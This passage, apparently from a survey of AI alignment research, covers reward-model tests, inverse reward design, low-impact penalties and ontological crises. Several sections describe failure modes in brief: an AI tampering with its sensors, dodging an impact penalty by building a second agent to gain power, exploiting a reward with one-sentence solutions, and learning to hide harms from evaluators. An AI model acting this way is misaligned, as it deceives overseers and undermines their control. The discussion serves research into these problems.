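| two steps, with the right answer to the first | 92% | 80% |

In the first step, the model decided that group membership mattered in 97% of the questions, although it mattered in only half. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the right decision, the model did well on both halves. On two of the other sets, supplying the right decision often made little difference.

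An instruction to avoid stereotypes had the opposite effect on the same model. It cut the model's difference awareness on the occupation questions from 77% to 5%, producing excess invariance where the other instruction had produced excess sensitivity.

These results are for language models answering questions, not reward models scoring answers, though Demir and colleagues' dependent prompt pairs could support a similar test of reward models. The answers to the value-based questions can also be disputed. People who oppose affirmative action would reject many of the "correct" answers about occupations, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the question sets whose values they accept.

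### Treating the written goal as evidence

All these tests depend on someone thinking of the relevant difference. Other methods try to protect things that nobody mentioned.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017. Instead of taking a written reward literally, the robot treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the environments the designer had in mind. If w is a possible true reward and w̃ is the written one, then

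P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃ | w)

P(w̃ | w) is high if a robot optimising w̃ in those environments would do well according to w.

Suppose the tidying robot's owner designs its reward for a kitchen that has no vase. The reward is 10 for a tidy room, minus 1 for each extra step. The robot then works in a room with a vase on the shortest path. A penalty for hitting a vase would not have changed the robot's behaviour in the kitchen, so its absence from the written reward is no evidence that the vase doesn't matter. If the robot treats 0 and 8 as the possible penalties, walking through the vase gives a reward of 10 − 8 = 2 in the worst case, while a detour of two extra steps gives 10 − 2 = 8. A robot that maximises its worst-case reward therefore takes the detour.

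In the original experiments, a robot crossed terrain that contained lava, which was not in the designer's environment. A robot that took its reward literally often crossed the lava, while the cautious robot mostly avoided it.

The main objection is that this robot would be just as careful with a harmless rug. In a room full of unfamiliar objects, it might do nothing useful. It also can't protect a vase that its model represents as bare floor, because it can be uncertain only about things the model represents.

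Later versions get more information from the designer. One has the designer choose between candidate rewards, and another lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combines them. In 2021, Jerry Zhi-Yang He and Anca Dragan proposed a method that searches for environments where the current reward is likely to fail, so the designer can revise the reward before the robot encounters them.

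### Learning from the state of the room

A robot can also learn what matters to people from what they have already done. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed inferring people's preferences from the state of the environment when the robot starts work. If an intact vase stands in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it, which suggests they don't want it broken.

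The robot considers several rewards people might have, simulates how they would have acted in the past under each, and calculates how likely those actions would be to produce the present state. Suppose people who didn't care about the vase would have a 5% chance of breaking it each day, while people who cared would never break it. If nobody cared, the chance that the vase would still be intact after 60 days is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. If the robot initially thought the two cases equally likely, it should be about 96% sure after 60 days that people care. After only one day, it would be about 51% sure.

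This works only for things people could have changed. A vase in a locked cupboard would survive whether or not anyone cared about it. People also put up with things they dislike, such as a leaking tap they can't afford to fix. A robot that misjudged what they could do might conclude they wanted the leak. The inference therefore needs a good model of both the environment and human behaviour.

The first version also required an exact model of how the environment worked, which limited it to small simulated worlds. In 2021, David Lindner and colleagues replaced that model with learned ones that simulate the past. Simulated robots could then learn some skills, such as balancing, from one or a few example states. Inferring the preferences of everyone who uses a building is much harder.

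### Limiting impact on billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to protect what people value without identifying it. Their AI has an ordinary goal, u, but pays a penalty for changing the world:

U = u − μR

R measures the AI's impact and μ sets how much it counts. To define R, they describe the world with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values form a group, so this is a form of coarse-graining. One version of the penalty is

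R = max over groups of |P(group if the AI is on) − P(group if the AI is off)|

The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the quantities. The hope is that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing many of the quantities, while the effects of a small, useful action would be too small to distinguish from noise.

Taking the maximum can give a low R even when the AI replaces every possible outcome with a different one. Suppose that without the AI, the world would end up in one of 1,000 equally likely groups, and that the AI moves it to one of 1,000 different groups, also equally likely. R is then only 0.001. Adding up the differences over all the groups and halving the total would give 1, the largest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein present the maximum as only one option, so this is a problem with the formula and not with the general idea.

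A deeper objection is that someone still has to choose variables that capture the changes that matter, and the method was supposed to reduce the need for such judgments. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats an example in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison.

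There may also be no safe value of μ. If μ is too high, the AI does nothing, because even a small visible action might affect how people think about AI. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that lowering μ slightly from there could lead straight to dangerous behaviour.

Later work has concentrated on what to compare the world with and how to measure the difference. Naiff and Goel describe three possible comparisons:

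| Compare the world with | Problem |
|---|---|
| how it was at the start | the AI tries to stop other people from changing anything |
| how it would be if the AI had never acted | the AI may undo its own good work |
| how it would be if the AI stopped acting now | stopping may itself be harmful, as for a car in a bend |

The problem in the middle row could make a robot catch a falling vase, collect its reward, and then smash the vase because it would have broken anyway.

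One newer measure, relative reachability, penalises an AI for making states harder to reach. For example, breaking a vase puts every state in which that vase is intact out of reach. The measure doesn't need a hand-picked list of quantities, but its basic version gives every state equal weight, so permanently breaking a worthless ornament could be penalised as heavily as destroying an heirloom. It also doesn't penalise an AI for causing a headache that passes, as long as all the later states remain reachable.

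Another measure, attainable utility, penalises changes in the AI's ability to achieve a set of other goals. The penalty covers increases as well as decreases, so it discourages the AI from gaining power. But Naiff and Goel report that the AI can avoid the penalty by building a second agent to gain power on its behalf, because the penalty measures only what the first agent can do.

### Scoring both errors together

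A paired test plan checks whether a reward model ignores what it should and responds to what it should. The items can come from the designer's written record of which differences count. Suppose the record says that formality matters only if the user asks for a particular style:

| Change to the answer | Prompt | Correct reaction | Error otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| reword a sentence | any | almost none | excess sensitivity |
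| replace a correct date with a wrong one | any | lower score | excess invariance |
| make the answer more formal | no style requested | almost none | excess sensitivity |
| make the answer more formal | casual style requested | lower score | excess invariance |

The last two rows use the same edit, so a model can get both right only by taking the prompt into account. The wrong date and the rewording should change about the same number of words, so that a model can't pass by reacting to the size of the edit. Items that the record marks "undecided" shouldn't count towards either error.

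Before testing, the tester needs to set a threshold below which a change in score counts as "almost none", such as a quarter of the average gap between the scores of good and bad answers. The excess sensitivity rate is the share of irrelevant edits that move the score by more than this threshold. The excess invariance rate is the share of relevant edits that fail to move the score that far in the right direction. A model that gives everything the same score has an excess sensitivity rate of 0% and an excess invariance rate of 100%.

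These rates depend on the chosen threshold. The tester can also check the model without a threshold by repeatedly drawing one relevant and one irrelevant edit at random and counting how often the relevant one changes the score more. For a model that doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of edit, this would happen about half the time.

The two error rates should stay separate, because their average can fall even when one of them rises sharply. Suppose training cuts excess sensitivity from 14% to 4% but raises excess invariance from 5% to 13%. The average falls from 9.5% to 8.5%, but the model misses more than twice as many changes that matter. With 200 items of each kind, a measured rate of 10% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

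The tester should then repeat the test on high-scoring answers found by a search or a trained language model. The one-sentence solution to every mathematics problem appeared only after training, so a test on ordinary solutions would have missed it.

To look for differences that nobody wrote down, the tester can search for pairs of outcomes that get nearly the same score but differ as much as possible in other ways. People then judge whether the two outcomes are equally good. If they prefer one, the designer can add the difference to the record and write new test items for it.

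## Keeping the choice intact when the AI's model of the world changes

A rule such as "ignore the lamp" is meaningful only while the AI's model contains a lamp. An AI's ontology is the set of objects and variables it uses to describe the world, and every grouping of states depends on that set. An AI that learns may replace its ontology, which can leave its old goal undefined. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In his example, an AI has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the AI then adopts quantum physics, its model may contain no atoms.

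Smaller changes cause the same problem. In *Masked IRL*, a language model marked each of 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant. If engineers replaced the three numbers for a person's position with a hundred describing their posture, the new numbers would be unmarked. Pärnpuu (2016) noted in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that programmers could still avoid the problem by managing such changes themselves. That is harder when a network learns its own representation, because retraining can change all of it at once.

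De Blanc considers defining the goal by the AI's sensor readings alone, since their format stays the same. He rejects this because people care about the world outside the sensors, and the AI might tamper with the readings.

### Splitting, merging and cutting across

Suppose an AI's goal is to make diamond, and its model describes matter as atoms of different elements. If it learns that carbon has isotopes, the old group "carbon" splits into carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14. Every new kind of atom belongs to exactly one old kind, so it can inherit that kind's value. If φ(s) is the old state that contains the new state s, the default is

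R_new(s) = R_old(φ(s))

A new model can also merge old groups, which is harmless only if the goal gave them equal value. Suppose the goal gives two points for a mined diamond and one for a lab-grown diamond, but the new model records only how the atoms are arranged. A mined diamond and a perfect lab-grown one then have the same description, and the goal doesn't determine whether that description is worth 1, 2 or something in between.

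Finally, new groups can partly overlap old ones. Suppose the goal rewards clear, sparkling stones, and the new model sorts stones by chemistry. The new model puts black diamonds together with clear ones and separates clear diamonds from cubic zirconia, which also sparkles. The old goal rewarded only some of the stones in the new group "diamond".

The AI could avoid both problems by keeping the old variables alongside the new ones. If it records both sparkle and chemistry, each new state falls within one old state, so the goal still applies. But the goal would still depend on sparkle, even if the people who asked for sparkling stones wanted diamond all along.

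So the old choice carries over by default only with splitting, and even then it may be wrong. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half the atoms in a carbon-14 diamond would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Someone who values diamonds because they last wouldn't want one. The AI whose goal described an archive only as ten tonnes of paper has the same problem, because learning to read wouldn't make it value the testimony more than the tax forms.

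The default also becomes riskier once the AI can tell the members of a group apart. Suppose a goal counts smiling faces, and the AI learns to distinguish happy smiles from forced ones. Before, it could only produce smiles in general, and some of them were happy. Now it can choose whichever kind is easier to produce, and the inherited values give it no reason to prefer the happy ones.

Some things don't clearly fit any group in the old model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on an online wiki about AI alignment, gives the example of chimpanzees. Suppose an AI's model divides the world into people and everything else. If the AI then learns that minds are made of parts, it has to decide which combinations of parts count as a person. Any rule for this also determines how much chimpanzees matter, even if nobody had them in mind.

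A verdict can also become wrong even if the groups stay the same. Pärnpuu distinguishes changes in a model's level of detail from changes in context. For instance, pointing a finger at someone is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. A robot that moves between the two can keep its variable for pointing, but has to change the value it assigns to pointing.

### Relations between models

Stuart Armstrong, in *"Generalised" models*, describes all these changes in one formalism. A generalised model has a set of features F, a set of possible environments E, and a probability distribution Q over those environments. The environments here are just the states of the model. A relation r connects each old state to the new states that could describe the same situation. It has to satisfy two conditions for every set A of old states and every set B of new ones:

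Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) and Q₁(B) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(B))

Here r(A) is the set of new states related to a member of A, and r⁻¹(B) is the set of old states related to a member of B. In other words, probability can move only between related states. The relation is a coarse-graining if it sends many old states to one new state, and a refinement if it sends one old state to many new ones.

For example, the robot's old model describes a single shelf as either tidy (probability 0.6, reward 1) or messy (probability 0.4, reward 0). A tidy shelf may be empty or full, but a messy one is always full. The table shows three possible new models.

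| New states and their probabilities | Relation to the old states | Values that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| tidy throughout (0.45), tidy only in front (0.15), messy (0.4) | "tidy" splits in two | 1, 1 and 0 |
| shelf present (1) | "tidy" and "messy" merge | none |
| empty (0.3), full (0.7) | "full" covers some tidy shelves and all messy ones | 1 for empty, none for full |

Even the top row, a refinement, shows the default's weakness, because a shelf with clutter hidden at the back still gets the full point.

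An average is a poor way to fill the gap in the bottom row, because it only reflects how often full shelves used to be tidy. Of the 0.7 probability of a full shelf, 0.3 comes from tidy shelves, so a full shelf would be worth 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43. A robot that maximised the resulting goal would earn more by throwing the plates away than by arranging them, although both would have earned a full point under the old goal.

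Armstrong thinks most model changes are refinements followed by improvements, where an improvement keeps the same states but gives them better probabilities. If so, old values carry over in most changes. However, he acknowledges that his formalism doesn't yet include improvements.

A refinement can also separate things that always used to go together. Armstrong's example is a Croatian in the 1980s who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. After Yugoslavia broke up, loyalty to Croatia and loyalty to Yugoslavia could require opposite choices. The person's earlier preferences, even if strong, may not have determined which loyalty should take priority.

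### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc's procedure searches for the relation between two models automatically. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. Both models have the same actions and possible observations.

The procedure searches for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. A new state's translated value is the average old value under that distribution. The procedure also searches for a map in the other direction, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹, although it may not be an exact inverse.

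Good maps should let each model imitate the other, as in bisimulation. To predict the result of an action in the new model, we can translate the new state into old states, apply the action there, and translate back. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The procedure minimises the total of four kinds of mismatch:

- between T₁ˣ and φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, for every action x
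- between T₀ˣ and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹, for every action x
- between A₁ and A₀φ
- between A₀ and A₁φ⁻¹

It measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as one approximates the other less well.

In de Blanc's worked example, an AI believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and kept the best map. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal.

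| New place | Matching old place | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates as most people would expect. For the other goal, the correct place depends on why the owner chose old place 3. If she wanted the robot next to the right end, it should go to place 4. If she wanted it two steps from the left end, it should go to place 3, which earns only half a point.

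Symmetry creates a worse ambiguity. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states. Suppose a robot's world has two identical-looking rooms, and the robot can only stay where it is or cross to the other room. Its owner wants it in the east room. If the new model also has two such rooms, matching east with east and matching east with west both fit perfectly. A search from a random starting point could find either map, and the second would send the robot to the wrong room. Averaging the two maps would remove the goal, because both rooms would have the same value.

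The ambiguity is harmless if the owner values both rooms equally, because both maps then give the same translated goal. More generally, if a goal is invariant under a symmetry of the old model, that symmetry can't make its translation ambiguous. For other goals, the designer has to supply information that determines which map to use, such as a record that the robot started in the east room.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also returns the best map it can find even when every map is bad, so a designer would need to treat a large remaining mismatch as a warning.

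### Finding diamond in an unfamiliar model

Arbital uses the example of diamond to show that the problem is hard even when the goal is precisely defined. The AI has to maximise the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Its programmers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how the AI's model represents it.

The article describes a hypothetical AI with unlimited computing power whose programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. They allow it to consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, so that a simple program can count the diamonds in each one. The AI then sees experiments that reveal nuclear physics. Most people would redefine carbon as atoms with six protons in the nucleus, but this AI can't consider a universe that contains protons. The simplest explanation it can still consider is that a giant computer, made of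 indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what the AI's camera shows. The AI would therefore try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer.

The effect is the same as if the AI could believe in nuclear physics but gave every universe without indivisible carbon atoms the same value. All possible futures of our universe would then be in one group, an extreme case of excess invariance.

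One proposed remedy is to have the AI build its models in a language that programmers can search. A program could look for a structural description of carbon, such as things made of six X, six Y and six Z that bind to four similar things, and repeat the search whenever the model changes. This description fits carbon-12, which has six electrons, six protons and six neutrons, but not carbon-14, which has eight neutrons. Choosing it therefore already decides a question about value, namely whether carbon-14 diamonds count.

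Another remedy is for the AI to ask its programmers when the match is ambiguous. Arbital warns that the AI also needs a definition of "programmer", which may fail in the same way. If the definition requires programmers to be made of carbon atoms, an AI whose model contains only quantum fields may not find any programmers.

A commenter on the article objects that the diamond example makes it tempting to define things by hand, which nobody expects to work for real human values. An AI that learned the meaning of "programmer" from experience could use the same method to find programmers under its new physics. Language models strengthen this objection, since they use words like "carbon" competently without hand-written definitions. But knowing what a word means doesn't make an AI pursue the thing the word refers to.

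### The pointers problem

People's own models can be wrong too. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people value latent variables in their models of the world, most of which they can't observe. For example, someone can care whether strangers they will never meet are happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing it. Someone could care about the happiness of ghosts in the same way, but that variable probably refers to nothing in the world. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in an AI's model corresponds to the variables people value.

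Suppose an AI asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures of them. People give low ranks to worlds whose pictures show mass graves, but don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may learn that people prefer massacres to be hidden.

Even perfectly rational choices wouldn't rule this out. Let u(X) be the value someone places on latent variables X, and let o and a be their observations and actions. We can replace u with

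u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | o, a]

which is the person's own estimate of u. Both lead to exactly the same choices, so no record of behaviour can show whether the person cares about the world or only about what they see and do.

Asking an AI directly has a similar weakness. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train an AI to report its beliefs about variables that its evaluators can't observe. In one example, an AI learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even when every label is right, the AI earns the same reward for reporting the truth as for predicting the engineer's opinion. The two differ only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that training can't guarantee an honest AI if the evaluator would make mistakes outside the training cases and the training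 method doesn't distinguish between AIs that perform equally well on those cases. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every AI that performs optimally will copy them.

The proof assumes that the AI and its evaluators use the same variables. If they don't, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

### Replies to the pointers problem

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that a very capable AI would probably understand what people mean by their words, including what they would mean if they were wiser. He regards getting the AI to care about this as a separate problem. If an alien learned exactly what human happiness is but didn't care about it, a better translation of the concept wouldn't help.

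Wentworth answered that people still have to specify what they mean well enough to train the AI on it. Suppose an AI wants someone to press a button, and that person promises to press it in exchange for a fusion generator design. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still deliver a design with side effects the person won't notice until later. Ngo's distinction is useful, but it doesn't help with ghosts, because there is nothing to translate.

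Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested treating the user's ontology as a loose framework that many worlds could fit. Every hypothesis the AI considers must then come with a map into that framework, so the reward is always defined and the AI doesn't have to find a map after its model changes. But the AI can't consider a world that doesn't fit, so the framework has to be loose enough to include the real one.

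Abram Demski, whose earlier work gave the problem its name, argues that nobody should impose a general translation rule from outside, because how to respond when a valued thing turns out not to exist is a question about the person's values. Suppose someone justifies most of their values, including honesty and hard work, by saying that these values please the ghosts of their ancestors. On learning that there are no ghosts, they could give up those values, keep them for other reasons, honour their ancestors in a more abstract sense, or keep most of the values and revise those that the belief had distorted. Demski wants the AI to learn which of these responses people would endorse after reflection, which may differ from their first reaction.

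Demski's other example is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition, but it may be a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. An AI that models only the symptoms has no variable called "depression" to reduce. Training the AI to convince people that they are cured, or making it use their cruder model, would be a mistake. Demski suggests relying on the AI's estimates of depression if people have good reason to believe they are more accurate than their own, much as they might trust an excellent psychiatrist.

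Wentworth agrees that some cases need this kind of reflection, but he expects a general method of matching variables to work for most. The method would have to report an error when no match exists instead of returning a wrong one.

### How far shared summaries help

The theorem on natural latents gives one condition under which a variable survives a change of model. If the old variable is natural, any new variable that explains the connection between the same two parts of the world determines the old one. Each group in the new model then lies inside a single old group, so the new model can split the old groups but can't merge them or combine parts of different ones.

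Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their concepts are likely to survive in future theories. The current and future theories need to agree only on predictions about the two parts. For example, the discovery of nuclei left most predictions about ordinary chemistry intact, which helps explain why "carbon" remained a useful concept.

Ghosts would fail this test because a believer might expect two mediums to report the same message from an ancestor, while an AI expects them to disagree. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to ghosts. It also can't protect a valued detail that exists in only one place. Even when the theorem guarantees that the old groups only split, it doesn't determine whether both halves should keep the old value, so it can't settle the question about carbon-14.

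### What a designer can do now

The reasons in the designer's written record help here, especially if each one includes the facts it depends on. Suppose the record says to ignore isotopes because they don't affect how long the diamond lasts. When the AI discovers radioactivity, it can tell from this reason that carbon-14 is an exception, which it couldn't tell from the instruction alone. In the corridor example, the owner's reason would determine whether the robot should go to place 3 or place 4.

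It also helps to keep examples in a form that doesn't depend on the AI's ontology, such as videos of shelves labeled with the owner's verdicts. After each change to the model, the designer can score the videos again and check whether any verdicts have changed. But an AI that has learned to predict the owner's opinion would also pass this check, so some examples should show things the owner missed at first and discovered later.

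The AI should also flag new distinctions inside old groups. It can't ask about all of them, because 20 new yes/no variables could split each old state into about a million. A practical rule is to flag a distinction if the AI's plans would greatly change the proportions within a group. Natural carbon contains roughly one carbon-14 atom in a trillion, so a plan to make diamonds that were half carbon-14 would need a human decision. A plan that left the proportion unchanged usually wouldn't need one, though this rule would miss cases where the old proportion was already harmful.

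Armstrong suggests that an AI should become more conservative when a change in its model of the world makes the concepts in its goal ambiguous. While it waits for a decision on how to extend the goal, it could restrict itself to plans that do well under every reasonable extension. An AI with the goal of making diamonds, for example, would make them from ordinary carbon.

The question should then be put to people again, in terms of consequences they understand. Few people have a view on neutron numbers, but many could say whether they mind a diamond slowly turning into nitrogen.

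If engineers update an AI system in separate versions, they can run these checks before releasing each one, so the AI doesn't have to work out for itself who its programmers are. A system that keeps learning while in use would need to pause when it finds an important new distinction, or continue under its old goal until someone answers.
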